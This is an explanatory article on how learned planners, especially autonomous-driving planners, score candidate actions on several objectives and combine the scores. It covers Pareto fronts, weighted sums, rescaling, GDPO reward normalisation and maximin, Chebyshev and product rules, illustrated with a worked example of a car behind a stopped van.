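# How learned planners score actions on several objectives and combine the scores

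## Scoring one action on several objectives

A planner is the part of an automated system that compares possible actions before the system takes one. In a learned planner, a model trained on data does some or all of the comparing. The simplest method is to give each action one number and choose the action with the highest number. Many planners instead predict several numbers for each action, one for each objective. A driving planner might predict how far the car gets, how close it comes to hitting something and how roughly it brakes. The planner then needs a rule for choosing an action from these numbers, and two reasonable rules can choose different actions.

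### The terms of reinforcement learning

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can learn to act from the consequences of its actions. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, defines the main terms. At each time step, an agent observes the *state* of its surroundings, takes an *action* and receives a *reward*, a number that is high when things go well. The state must contain everything about the past that affects the future, so that the probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action. A problem with this property is called a Markov decision process, or MDP.

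The agent's aim is a large total and not a large next reward. The *return* is that total, usually with later rewards discounted:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, a reward at the tenth step counts for about 0.39 of the same reward at the first. A *policy* is a rule that gives the action to take in each state, or the probability of taking each one. The *value* of a state is the return an agent can expect from there under a given policy, and the value of an action is the return it can expect if it takes that action first and then follows the policy. Both values depend on the policy, so pulling out to overtake is worth more if a competent driver handles what follows.

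Because returns are sums, the value of a state equals the expected next reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. This recursion is called the Bellman equation, and most standard algorithms use it.

The designer chooses what counts as an action. Sutton and Barto illustrate this with an exercise about driving, where the actions could be pedal and steering wheel movements, tyre torques, the driver's muscle twitches or choices of where to go. For the driving planners discussed here, an action is usually a trajectory, which is a planned path with timing for the next few seconds.

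### A reward with several components

Sutton and Barto allow states and actions to be lists of numbers, but say rewards are "always single numbers". *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues, 2013) defines a multi-objective Markov decision process, in which the reward is a vector with one component for each objective. States, actions, probabilities and discounting stay the same. Returns add up component by component, so an agent that receives (1, −2) and then (3, 0), with a discount factor γ of 0.9, has a return of (3.7, −2). The expected return under a policy is also a vector, called the value vector.

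When an action's value is a vector instead of a single number, "best" is no longer well defined. One vector may be higher on progress and another higher on safety, and the mathematics alone doesn't rank them. Roijers and colleagues rank them with a scalarisation function, which takes the vector and a set of weights and returns one number. *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) calls this a utility function, a name that emphasises what the outcome is worth to somebody. Here, "utility function" means a function that gives the worth of a whole vector of returns, and "combination rule" means whatever rule a planner applies to the scores of its candidates.

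### Propose, predict, combine, act

A planner with several objectives proposes candidate actions, predicts a score vector for each, combines the scores in each vector to rank the candidates, and takes the top-ranked action.

The driving planner CLOVER (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses two networks. The first proposes 64 trajectories from camera images and the car's own motion. Each trajectory covers the next four seconds with eight positions and headings, half a second apart. The second network, the scorer, takes each trajectory and the scene as input and predicts how well the trajectory would do on collision avoidance, staying on the drivable area, time to collision, progress and comfort. A fixed formula combines these predictions into one score, and the planner selects the trajectory with the highest score.

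*SparseDriveV2* (2026) scores a fixed vocabulary of trajectories instead of generating new ones for each scene. *PlanWAM* (2026) gives each of its 64 candidates six scores, each from a separate output. *RiSE-Drive* (Zhao, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes the procedure in a general form, in which candidate *i* has a score vector **s**ᵢ and the planner picks the candidate with the largest weighted sum λ·**s**ᵢ, where λ holds one weight per score. CLOVER's formula is not a weighted sum, because it uses the official metric of the NAVSIM driving benchmark, which multiplies some of the scores.

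A planner can select a good trajectory only if it has proposed one. Ang and colleagues point out that even a rich set of candidates doesn't help if the scorer ranks an unsafe one highest.

Scoring actions this way partly resembles reinforcement learning. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats the scorer as a reward function and the space of all trajectories as the set of actions, then searches that space for a trajectory better than the original proposals. But Ang and colleagues say CLOVER is not reinforcement learning, because it doesn't learn by trying actions and observing the results. All its feedback comes from recorded scenes and a rule-based evaluator.

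### A car behind a stopped van

A small example with invented scores is enough to compare the rules. A car has come up behind a van stopped in its lane, and there is traffic in the oncoming lane. The planner scores four candidate actions from 0 to 1 on progress and on safety, where higher is better.

| Candidate | Progress | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 |
| Edge out | 0.4 | 0.55 |
| Overtake | 1 | 0.1 |
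| Edge out and brake hard | 0.35 | 0.5 |

Wait is the safest action but makes no progress. Overtake passes the van but comes close to the oncoming cars. Edge out falls between them. Edge out and brake hard is slightly worse than Edge out on both scores (it is *dominated*), so there is no reason to prefer it if only these two scores matter. The table alone doesn't show which of the other three is best.

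An action's score depends on how the planner or benchmark computes it. *nuReasoning* (2026), a driving dataset and benchmark, defines progress as the distance a trajectory covers along the route divided by the distance covered in the recorded drive, capped at 1. If the recorded car hardly moved, every trajectory scores 1. Under this definition, Wait would score 1 for progress if the recorded driver had stayed behind the van. Wait scores 0 in the table because progress there is measured against getting past the van.

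The middling safety scores also depend on the choice of a continuous scale. A pass/fail test for collisions would give Edge out either 1 or 0. *Mosaic* (2026), a system that combines rule-based and learned planners, replaces the pass/fail decisions of an earlier benchmark with continuous scores so that it can tell candidates apart. For instance, its time-to-collision score is the predicted time until the first collision as a fraction of three seconds, so a collision 1.5 seconds away scores 0.5. The safety scores here are likewise best read as grades. If they were probabilities of avoiding a crash, Overtake would crash nine times out of ten.

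### How far ahead a score reaches

A score can cover the next moment, a whole trajectory, or everything that comes afterwards, and the same action can score differently on each. Overtake is harmless in the first tenth of a second, because the car is still in its own lane, but over four seconds it is the most dangerous candidate in the table. Wait makes no progress over four seconds, but the road may be clear after ten. The scores in the table are trajectory scores and leave out anything after the last planned position.

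*CarlHOI* (Lin and Kocsis, 2026) describes a planner that uses all three. It steers teams of simulated humanoid robots that carry a table or a sofa around obstacles. Every half second it compares nine commands, such as "keep heading for the goal" or "aim 30 degrees to the left". For each command, a learned model predicts, at intervals of a sixth of a second, how much closer the load will get to the goal, how likely the team is to fail (a robot falls or the load drops) and how likely a robot is to touch a wall. The planner weights these three predictions and adds them up over nine intervals, or 1.5 seconds. With the weights used, a failure predicted with certainty counts as much as losing three metres of progress, and touching a wall for the full 1.5 seconds counts as much as losing 30 centimetres.

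The planner adds to this sum a learned value for everything after the 1.5 seconds. Lin and Kocsis include this value because a detour around a wall first takes the load away from the goal, so a short horizon can count it as a loss. The model learned the value from returns that the existing carrying policy achieved under the commands in the training records, so it only forecasts how that policy would continue. The value is also a single number, so it doesn't show whether a command scores badly because of slow progress or a likely fall, as the scores for the first 1.5 seconds do.

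Designers must choose how far ahead to score a trajectory. *CoPlanner* (2025) first scores only a short opening segment of each plan and discards any plan that scores zero. If no plans remain, the car brakes hard. Otherwise, it scores the remaining plans over eight seconds, twice CLOVER's horizon. Zhao and colleagues argue that existing scorers still miss delayed failures, in which several candidates get similar scores but the selected one goes wrong later because of how other road users react.

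Some harms need to be judged at each moment rather than over a longer period. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car that hits something. The risk of injury rises faster than the force of the impact, so one hard crash is more dangerous than many light bumps with the same total force. A planner that scored only the total force over a trip would treat the two as equal. Whether a planner combines the objectives at each step or at the end can change which policy is best, unless it uses a weighted sum.

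### When to keep the objectives apart

Some researchers hold that it is always possible to merge the objectives into one reward at the start and use standard methods. Roijers and colleagues think that answering this view takes more than pointing out that real problems have several objectives. They split the merger into two steps, first specifying the scalarisation function and then constructing an ordinary MDP whose expected return equals the scalarised value. They describe three situations in which one of these steps is impossible, infeasible or undesirable.

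**The weights are unknown when planning happens.** Roijers and colleagues imagine a public transport system that has to keep both travel times and pollution low. Both can be expressed in money, but the operator has to buy pollution credits, whose market price constantly changes, and making a new plan every day may take too long. The operator can instead compute a set of policies in advance that includes an optimal one for any price, then look up the right one when the price is known. This takes more computation than making a single plan, but it only has to be done once.

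When a person will choose among the results, the planner should drop the policies that no weighting of the objectives would favour and show people the rest. Suppose a new train line would make the transport system more efficient but spoil a beautiful view. Roijers and colleagues accept that the view could be priced, say from the fall in nearby house prices, but object that this forces people to state their preferences in an unnatural way, since weighing hypothetical trade-offs is harder than picking from actual alternatives. Weighing them is harder still for a committee whose members disagree. *Multi-Objective Planning under Uncertainty* (Whiteson and Roijers, 2016) uses the example of medical treatment, with its chances of cure, side effects and death.

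**The weights are known but the combination is not linear.** The scalarisation function is available, but the second step is difficult. A weighted sum avoids this difficulty because the weighted sum of the totals equals the total of the weighted sums, so one can apply the weights to each reward as it arrives and solve an ordinary MDP. Whiteson and Roijers call this the only case that needs no multi-objective methods. With a nonlinear rule, combining the rewards at each step and adding up the results does not generally give the same score as combining the totals.

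Vamplew and Foale (2026), in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, give a small example in which the best action depends on an earlier reward. An agent's first step gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal chance and leads to the same state either way. The agent then chooses between an action that gives (4, 0) and one that gives (0, 4). Utility is the smaller of the two totals, a simple standard of fairness between objectives. An agent that remembers its first reward picks the opposite one, finishes with (4, 4) and gets a utility of 4 every time. An agent that sees only the current state picks the same objective again half the time, finishes those episodes with zero on the other, and averages a utility of 2. Under a weighted sum with equal weights, the first reward would not matter, because both actions would add the same amount.

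So the best action depends on rewards already received, which the ordinary state leaves out. One can add running totals of these rewards to the state, but Roijers and colleagues warn that this may create so many states that the problem becomes intractable.

Hayes and colleagues adopt these three situations and add others, including preferences that change over time. They also argue that keeping objectives separate helps a system explain its choices, even when merging them would be easy. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it did not swerve. A robot with a single merged value can only report that swerving would have scored 3.451 lower. With separate objectives, it could report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute that estimate, or accept it but disagree about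 how much bumping into the dog matters.

A planner like CLOVER can apply its fixed, nonlinear formula without difficulty, because it has 64 finished score vectors and only needs to evaluate the formula once for each. The formula seems to place it in the third situation, but the difficulty that Roijers and colleagues describe arises when rewards accumulate over a series of decisions. A car does make a series of decisions as it drives and replans, but the planner scores each one as though it were the only one.

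## Undominated actions and weighted sums

Once a planner has a score vector for every candidate action, it can discard some candidates before anyone decides how much progress matters compared with safety. Choosing among the rest requires a rule for combining the scores, and the most common rule is the weighted sum. It is easy to compute and explain, but it never selects some reasonable compromises, and its weights mean little without knowing the scales of the scores.

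### Dominance and the Pareto front

One candidate *dominates* another if it scores at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. For example, "Edge out" dominates "Edge out and brake hard". None of "Wait", "Edge out" and "Overtake" dominates another, because the ones that make more progress are less safe. The candidates in the list that no other candidate dominates form the *Pareto front*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto. The same definitions apply to policies, with value vectors in place of scores.

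To justify discarding dominated candidates, Roijers and colleagues assume only that the combination rule is *strictly monotonically increasing*, meaning that the combined score rises whenever one score rises and none falls. Under any such rule, "Edge out" beats "Edge out and brake hard". A looser rule may let a dominated candidate tie with one that dominates it (at the extreme, a rule could give every candidate zero), but a planner can still keep only the front without lowering the best combined score available.

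Dominance discards few candidates once there are more than two or three objectives. Suppose that every score is an independent random number. The chance that one candidate dominates another is then 1 in 4 with two objectives and 1 in 64 with six. In a list of 64 candidates, on average about 5 would be undominated with two objectives and about 42 with six. A real planner can probably discard more, because real scores are not independent. For example, a trajectory that hits something also tends to have a short time to collision. But adding an objective can bring a dominated candidate into the front, and it can remove a candidate only by breaking an exact tie. Suppose the planner also scored how much room each candidate leaves for a cyclist. "Edge out and brake hard" would then join the front if it left even slightly more room than "Edge out".

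Fronts of policies can be far larger than this. Roijers and colleagues warn that they may be "prohibitively large" and full of policies that hardly differ. One remedy they describe is to choose a tolerance, ε, and keep a smaller set that contains, for every possible policy, one that is at most ε worse on any objective. Hayes and colleagues object to treating the front as the answer, because a lot of computing time may go into policies that are of no use to the person choosing. They would start from what is already known about that person's utility function and about which kinds of policy are acceptable, and compute only the policies that could still turn out best.

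### A weight as an exchange rate

A weighted sum multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results. By convention the weights are positive and sum to 1, so two objectives need only one number, *w*:

combined score = *w* × progress + (1 − *w*) × safety

Each weight is the value of one more unit of its score, so the ratio of the weights is an exchange rate. A planner with this rule will trade up to *w*/(1 − *w*) units of safety for one unit of progress. That limit is one unit of safety at *w* = 0.5 and four units at *w* = 0.8.

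Sometimes the designer can look up the exchange rate between objectives. Roijers and colleagues imagine a mining company whose policies yield different amounts of several minerals. Each objective is the number of kilos of one mineral, each weight is that mineral's price per kilo, and the weighted sum is the total value of the minerals. For a car, getting past a van has no market price, so the designer has to choose the rate. The rate is also constant, so a fall in safety from 1 to 0.9 counts exactly as much as a fall from 0.2 to 0.1, though many people would give up far more to avoid the second.

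The three undominated candidates get these combined scores:

| Weight on progress (*w*) | Wait | Edge out | Overtake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.475 | 0.55 |
| 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.43 | 0.82 |

Wait scores highest until *w* reaches about 0.474, where it and Overtake both score 0.526. Above that, Overtake scores highest. Raising *w* from 0.47 to 0.48 therefore switches the car from the most cautious action to the most daring one. Edge out never scores highest, and it scores lowest of the three when *w* is between about 0.43 and 0.53, where a designer who wanted a balanced car would probably look.

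### The compromise that no weights select

Edge out never has the highest weighted sum because the first step away from Wait gives up more safety per unit of progress than the second. Moving from Wait to Edge out gains 0.4 of progress and loses 0.45 of safety, or 1.125 units of safety per unit of progress. Moving from Edge out to Overtake gains another 0.6 of progress and loses another 0.45 of safety, or only 0.75 units of safety per unit of progress. A weighted sum trades safety for progress at a constant rate, so any weights that rank Edge out above Wait also rank Overtake above Edge out.

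On a graph with progress on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, Edge out lies below the straight line between Wait and Overtake. At a progress score of 0.4, the line is at a safety score of 0.64, but Edge out has only 0.55. If its safety score were 0.7, Edge out would lie above the line and have the highest weighted sum for any *w* between about 0.43 and 0.5.

The argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Suppose candidate C lies below the line between A and B, so that some average of A's and B's vectors scores higher than C on every objective. For any positive weights, that average then has a higher weighted sum than C. Its weighted sum is the same average of A's and B's weighted sums, so it can't be higher than the larger of the two. Therefore A or B also has a higher weighted sum than C. The same reasoning applies with more objectives, though the average may need more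 than two candidates.

The *convex hull* is the set of candidates or policies that rank first for at least one choice of weights. Roijers and colleagues point out that this is narrower than the ordinary geometric hull, which also includes the outermost points on the bad side. In the van example, the convex hull contains Wait and Overtake, while the Pareto front also includes Edge out.

Vamplew, Yearwood and colleagues (2008), in *On the limitations of scalarisation for multi-objective reinforcement learning of Pareto fronts*, extended this into a general argument against using scalarisation to find Pareto-optimal policies. They argued that systems should produce a set of solutions that approximates the front, and built three test problems with known fronts so that others could measure what a method misses. Shah and Jeewa (2025), in *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL*, compared algorithms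 on problems with discrete actions and found that scalarisation functions often approximate the front poorly.

A weighted sum can also miss a point because suitable weights weren't tried. Deep Sea Treasure is a standard test in which a submarine on a small grid trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. In *A Distributional View on Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Abdolmaleki, Huang and colleagues (2020) trained policies on it with 101 evenly spaced weightings and found eight of the ten points on the front. They expected that better-chosen weights would have found the other two, whereas no weights would make a weighted sum select Edge out.

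A weighted sum's failure to select a compromise below the line matters only if someone wants that compromise. If the exchange rate is constant, as with minerals sold at market prices, a candidate below the line is worth less than one of its neighbours and a planner should ignore it. But in the mining example from Roijers and colleagues, two sites each hold one mineral, and a third holds both but has less in total. The owner may prefer the third because it partly satisfies two clients with different interests, and no pair of prices reproduces that preference. Someone who would rather creep forward than either sit behind a van or pull out into traffic also needs a different rule, such as one that multiplies the scores.

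### Choosing at random between the extremes

One answer to the objection is to let the planner choose at random. If the car overtakes with probability *p* and otherwise waits, its average progress is *p* and its average safety is 1 − 0.9*p*. As *p* goes from 0 to 1, these averages trace the line from Wait to Overtake. With *p* at 0.45, they are 0.45 and 0.595, both better than Edge out's. The random choice dominates Edge out for any *p* from 0.4 to 0.5.

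This holds generally. Roijers and colleagues prove that mixtures of neighbouring policies on the convex hull can match or beat the average result of every other policy. Painter, Lacerda and Hawes (2020) state in *Convex Hull Monte-Carlo Tree-Search* that the Pareto front and the convex hull are the same set if stochastic policies are allowed. Roijers and colleagues conclude that a planner needs the full Pareto front only if the combination rule may be nonlinear and the policies must be deterministic, a consequence they had not seen stated before.

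The reply is correct about averages over many cars, or over one car's encounters with many vans. In a single encounter, the car either waits and makes no progress or overtakes with a safety score of 0.1, so no passenger gets the average safety score of 0.595. If a hundred cars follow the policy with *p* at 0.45, about 45 of them pull out into traffic, and their passengers are no safer because the other 55 wait.

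For this reason, Roijers and colleagues think that flipping a coin may be inappropriate when choosing a patient's treatment. Hayes and colleagues add that nobody should consider a dam policy with some chance of opening the gates and flooding the town below, however good its other outcomes are. Mixing is easier to accept for quantities that add up over time. A daily commuter, for example, may care only about the average travel time, in which case a fast day can offset a slow one.

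A deterministic policy can get a similar result by alternating between actions. In an example that Roijers and colleagues adapt from earlier work, an agent repeatedly chooses among three actions with rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). With a discount factor of 0.9, always taking the third action gives a return of (10, 10). Alternating between the first two gives about (15.8, 14.2), which is better on both objectives. A car could likewise wait behind one van and overtake the next without tossing a coin, but it would still make the dangerous overtakes.

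A weighted sum also doesn't help in choosing *p*. At *w* = 0.474 every mixture of Wait and Overtake has the same combined score, and at any other weight either Wait or Overtake alone scores higher than every mixture. A designer who wants the 45% policy must therefore choose that number by some other rule. Averages can also hide differences in risk that would matter to a cautious person. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) proposes a set of policies larger than the Pareto front. This set is based on comparing whole distributions of outcomes, and it keeps every policy that a risk-averse person might consider best.

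### Measuring and computing fronts

To compare methods for finding fronts, researchers usually measure the quality of each front by its *hypervolume*. With two objectives, this is the area that the front's points dominate, down to a reference point that is worse than all of them. With more objectives, it is a volume.

For the van, the hypervolume is 0.28 with the reference point at (0, 0). Removing Edge out reduces it to 0.1, so Edge out contributes 0.18. Wait contributes nothing because its rectangle has zero width, even though it is the only candidate that scores above 0.55 on safety. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), Wait contributes 0.45. This dependence on the reference point is awkward for a measure of quality because the choice of point is arbitrary.

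Hayes and colleagues recommend other measures, mainly because hypervolume doesn't correspond to anything a user values. A policy at the far end of a front may add a lot of volume even if no user is interested in it, while a valuable policy close to existing ones adds almost none. They also consider hypervolume inapplicable when the utility function is linear, because it includes area from points that no weighted sum would select. Edge out is such a point, and it supplies almost two-thirds of the area. They prefer measures based on how much utility a user would lose. One they find more useful than hypervolume is the smallest ε for which every point on the true front has a substitute in the set that is at most ε worse on each objective. If Edge out were missing from the set, the best substitute would be Wait, which is 0.4 worse on progress. The measure would be 0.45 if Wait were missing and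 0.6 if Overtake were, so all three actions have some importance under it.

Finding the front of 64 scored trajectories takes only 2,016 pairwise comparisons. Finding a front of policies takes much more computation because each point on it is a controller that has to be trained. An older method stored a separate neural network for every point and needed thousands of them for three or more objectives. *MO-Playground* (Janwani, Novoseller et al., 2026) instead trains one network that takes a set of weights as input and outputs the parameters of a controller for those weights. By running thousands of simulations in parallel on GPUs, it approximated a front for a simulated humanoid robot with six objectives, including smoothness, energy use and arm swing, in about two hours. The paper reports speed-ups of 26 to 271 times over an earlier method that ran on CPUs, as well as larger hypervolumes.

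Training still relies on weighted sums, so the method searches only for convex fronts. A robot gait in the same position as Edge out would be missing from the result, even with more computing power.

*Post Hoc Extraction of Pareto Fronts for Continuous Control* (Thakar, Dixit and Tumer, 2026) starts from controllers already trained on one objective each, such as speed or energy use. The method finds the widest gap in the current front and computes the weights that point to the middle of that gap. It then trains a new controller to imitate recorded actions, giving most influence to those that score well under these weights. On five simulated robots, it produced fronts comparable to those of established methods with far less new simulation. The paper gives the reduction as up to 1,000 times in one place and 100,000 times in another. The method suits the common situation in which a team trains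 a robot for speed and later decides that it should also be stable.

### Why the same weights mean different things

So far both scores have run from 0 to 1. If the planner measured progress in metres instead, and getting past the van took 20 metres, Overtake would score 20 rather than 1. It would then beat Wait at any *w* above 0.043, instead of 0.474. At *w* = 0.3, the car would now overtake instead of waiting, though nothing about the road had changed. Abdolmaleki and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot, for which one might measure work in square feet, energy use in kilowatt-hours and motor strain in newtons. Choosing weights for these takes trial and error, because a sensible weight has to reflect both the designer's preference and the size of the units.

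Using the same scale for every score doesn't fully solve the problem. Only differences between candidates affect the ranking (adding 10 to every safety score changes nothing), so a score that hardly varies has little influence. If Wait still scores 1 on safety but Overtake now scores 0.9, Overtake wins at any *w* above about 0.09, and a planner with equal weights would in effect rank the two actions by progress alone.

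Whether that is a fault depends on why the scores are so close together. If the oncoming lane is nearly empty, overtaking is almost as safe as waiting, and the planner should choose by progress. If the lane is full and the scorer has learned to give every action a safety score near 1, the planner is ignoring a real danger. Because the scores are identical in both cases, any automatic correction for spread will treat them alike and be wrong in one of them.

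### Rescaling the scores to match

The most direct correction is to rescale one score until it varies about as much as the other. *Traj-LeWM* (Huang, Ding et al., 2026) does this in a planner for robots that work from camera images. A learned model predicts, in a compressed internal form, how the scene will change under each candidate sequence of actions. An earlier planner, LeWM, ranked candidates only by how far the predicted end state was from the goal. Traj-LeWM adds a second score for the whole predicted path. It learns this score by comparing expert trajectories with altered copies and with the planner's own failures.

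The two costs have no common unit, so Huang and colleagues multiply the path cost by a factor that makes its interquartile range equal to that of the endpoint cost. The interquartile range is the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the candidates' costs, so a few extreme values hardly affect it. The planner then adds the two costs, with a weight λ on the rescaled path cost. At λ = 1 both costs have equal spread, which makes λ easier to interpret than a weight on the raw path cost.

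In simulation, Traj-LeWM succeeded in 99% of attempts at pushing a block, 88% at handling a cube, 93% at reaching with an arm and 94% at moving between two rooms, compared with 96%, 74%, 86% and 87% for LeWM. Part of the gain came from training, because learning the path cost also improved the model's representation of the scene. With the trained model held fixed, the average success rate was 89.0% when ranking by the endpoint alone, 80.3% by the path alone and 93.5% by both. On a real robot arm, Traj-LeWM succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts and LeWM in 10, a result that Huang and colleagues treat as preliminary.

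These figures support using both costs, but they don't show whether scaling by the interquartile range works better than other ways of scaling. Both costs are imperfect predictions of whether the robot will reach its goal, so giving them similar influence is a natural starting point. But when objectives conflict, as progress and safety do, equal spread isn't obviously desirable.

Rescaling also makes the choice depend on which other candidates are in the list. Suppose the planner behind the van divided each score by its range, the gap between the highest and the lowest. Progress has a range of 1 and safety a range of 0.9, which moves the switch from Wait to Overtake from *w* = 0.474 to 0.5. Now add a fifth candidate, stopping across the centre line, with 0.1 for progress and 0 for safety. Edge out dominates it, so no sensible rule would select it. But it increases the range of the safety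 scores to 1, which moves the switch back to 0.474, and a planner with *w* at 0.49 changes its choice from Wait to Overtake. Dividing by the interquartile range instead makes such shifts smaller in a list of several hundred candidates, but it doesn't rule them out.

### Limiting each objective's influence

In 2020 Abdolmaleki and colleagues introduced MO-MPO, a method designed to avoid weights on rewards. It learns a separate value for each objective and improves a policy in repeated small steps. At each step it computes, for each objective separately, how the current policy should change to do better on that objective. The designer limits the size of each change, measured by how far the action probabilities move (the KL divergence). The method then fits one new policy to all of these changes. An objective with a higher limit has more influence on the new policy.

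Multiplying a reward by a constant does not change the proposals in this procedure. Each proposal weights actions in proportion to exp(*Q*/η), where *Q* is the action's value on that objective and η is a number that the method adjusts until the change just meets the limit. If every *Q* becomes 20 times larger, so does η, and *Q*/η stays the same.

Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested this on a problem with three actions, one best for the first objective, one best for the second and one in between. When the two rewards had comparable scales, the weighted sum and MO-MPO learned similar policies. After the researchers multiplied the first reward by 20, the weighted sum favoured the first objective even with weights of 0.1 for the first and 0.9 for the second, while MO-MPO's policies didn't change. The pattern was the same for a simulated humanoid that had to run fast without using much energy.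 With an energy penalty 10 times larger, MO-MPO's policies still ran well but the weighted-sum policies didn't. MO-MPO's Pareto front had a hypervolume of 69 million, compared with 26 million for the weighted sum. The two methods did equally well in a task where the objectives agreed and had similar scales.

In one task, which involved imitating recorded human movement, the weighted sum instead had the larger hypervolume. Abdolmaleki and colleagues discount this result because the only policies it found that MO-MPO's did not dominate had extreme scores, either very low or very high, on one of the five objectives, and because its movements looked more jittery. Hayes and colleagues later described this weakness of hypervolume, but the objection still calls for some caution because Abdolmaleki and colleagues raised it about a result that favoured the competing method.

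Ignoring scale also has a drawback. The limits set how strongly each objective may influence the policy, not how much of one the designer would trade for another. If the designer makes a collision penalty 20 times larger because the collisions are 20 times worse, MO-MPO cancels the change, just as it would cancel a change of units. The designer has to raise the collision limit by hand, and no formula gives the right amount.

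### Normalising rewards before adding them

The same question also arises in training language models, where developers now often reward several things at once, such as a correct answer, a short answer and the right format. A common training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write several answers to each question. It calculates each answer's *advantage* by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes answers with a high advantage more likely. With several rewards, developers usually add them up first and then normalise the total in this way. *Decomposer* (2026), which describes a system that turns musical scores into programs, explains that a reward that varies a lot can then dominate the total even if the others have substantial weights.

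Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, found a second problem with this order. Suppose there are two rewards, each 0 or 1, and two groups of two answers. In both groups the first answer earns nothing, while the second earns one reward in the first group and both rewards in the second. Summing the rewards and then normalising gives advantages of −0.71 and 0.71 in both groups, so the model learns no more from an answer that earned both rewards than from one that earned only one. Their method, GDPO, normalises each reward separately within the group and then adds the results, which makes the second group's advantages −1.41 and 1.41, twice those of the first. A final step rescales the advantages across the whole training batch so that they don't grow with the number of rewards.

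They tested it on three kinds of task:

- **Calling software tools.** With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 32.8% with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO over five training runs, and the share of correctly formatted answers was 80.7% against 76.3%.
- **Mathematics.** Two rewards, for correctness and for staying under 4,000 tokens, pulled against each other. Across three models and five sets of problems, GDPO was more accurate than GRPO in 10 of 15 comparisons, less accurate in four and level in one. It produced fewer over-long answers in all 15.
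- **Programming.** With two rewards GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks. With three, pass rates were about the same, but fewer of GDPO's responses ran over the length limit and less of its code had bugs.

The improvement is real but less uniform than the paper's summary suggests when it says that GDPO "consistently outperforms GRPO". GDPO also doesn't remove the conflict between the rewards. On hard competition problems, the smallest mathematics model solved 29.8% before this training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO kept nearly all of the model's accuracy while cutting the share of over-long answers from 91.5% to 6.5%. Other groups soon adopted the method, for instance to train search agents in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) and to design molecules in *C-MORAL* (2026).

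GDPO works during training, so it changes what a model learns and not how a planner ranks a finished list. But like the range in the van example, the standard deviation depends on the rest of the group. If one answer in 16 is too long, it gets an advantage of −3.75 on the length reward. If half are too long, each gets −0.97. The penalty for the same fault varies by a factor of almost four, so a weight on the normalised reward is no longer a fixed exchange rate.

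Liu and colleagues also tested whether changing the weights had the effect a designer would expect, and mostly it did not. They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length, which should have produced longer and more accurate answers. Cutting the length weight to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of over-long answers to the competition problems by at most 1.3 percentage points under either method, and not always in the expected direction. The effect was clear only at 0.25. Their explanation is that keeping an answer short is much easier than getting it right, so the model learns to keep answers short first, almost regardless of the weights. Normalising a reward corrects for its spread but not for how difficult it is to earn.

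Changing the reward itself worked better. A short answer now earned the length reward only if it was also correct. With GDPO, the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, and its share of over-long answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under this new reward, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of over-long answers, as a designer would expect.

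## Products, vetoes and worst-score rules

Some combination rules select Edge out where a weighted sum does not, because they limit how far a good score can make up for a bad one. Their drawback is that a single zero can rule out an action regardless of its other scores, which is more appropriate for collisions than for progress.

### Three rules that select the compromise

*Maximin* ranks each candidate by its lowest score and takes the one whose lowest score is highest. The *Chebyshev rule* starts from an ideal point, which has the best score on every objective. It multiplies a candidate's shortfall on each objective by a weight and takes the candidate whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. The *product* rule multiplies the scores together. Here are the results for the van, with an ideal point of (1, 1) and both Chebyshev weights set to 1:

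| Candidate | Lowest score | Largest shortfall | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Edge out | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.22 |
| Overtake | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Edge out and brake hard | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.175 |

All three rules choose Edge out. Maximin and Chebyshev have to agree here because a shortfall from 1 is 1 minus the score, but they can disagree once the weights differ. With a weight of *w* on the progress shortfall and 1 − *w* on the safety shortfall, the Chebyshev rule selects Wait when *w* is below 0.31, Edge out from 0.31 to 0.6, and Overtake above 0.6. More generally, Murillo-González, Ali and Liu (2026) explain in *Adaptive Smooth Tchebycheff Attention for Multi-Objective Policy Optimization* that the Chebyshev rule can reach any Pareto-optimal solution, whatever the shape of the front.

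Van Moffaert, Drugan and Nowé, in *Scalarized Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, tested the Chebyshev rule on agents that keep a separate value for each objective and choose the action closest to the ideal point. The ideal point isn't known in advance, so the agent uses the best value it has seen so far on each objective plus a small constant. In their version of Deep Sea Treasure, every compromise, like Edge out, lies below the line between the extremes. Across a range of weights, the Chebyshev agents reached an average hypervolume of 938, against 762 for the weighted sum. With the standard treasure values, the nearest and richest treasures alone give a hypervolume of exactly 762, and the full front gives 1,155. So the weighted sum found only the two extremes, and the Chebyshev agents still missed some of the compromises between them.

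A worst-score rule compares actions only by their worst scores. If a second version of Edge out had the same progress score of 0.4 but a safety score of 0.9, maximin would rank the two equally, although one dominates the other. A planner with this rule needs a tie-break, such as the sum of the scores.

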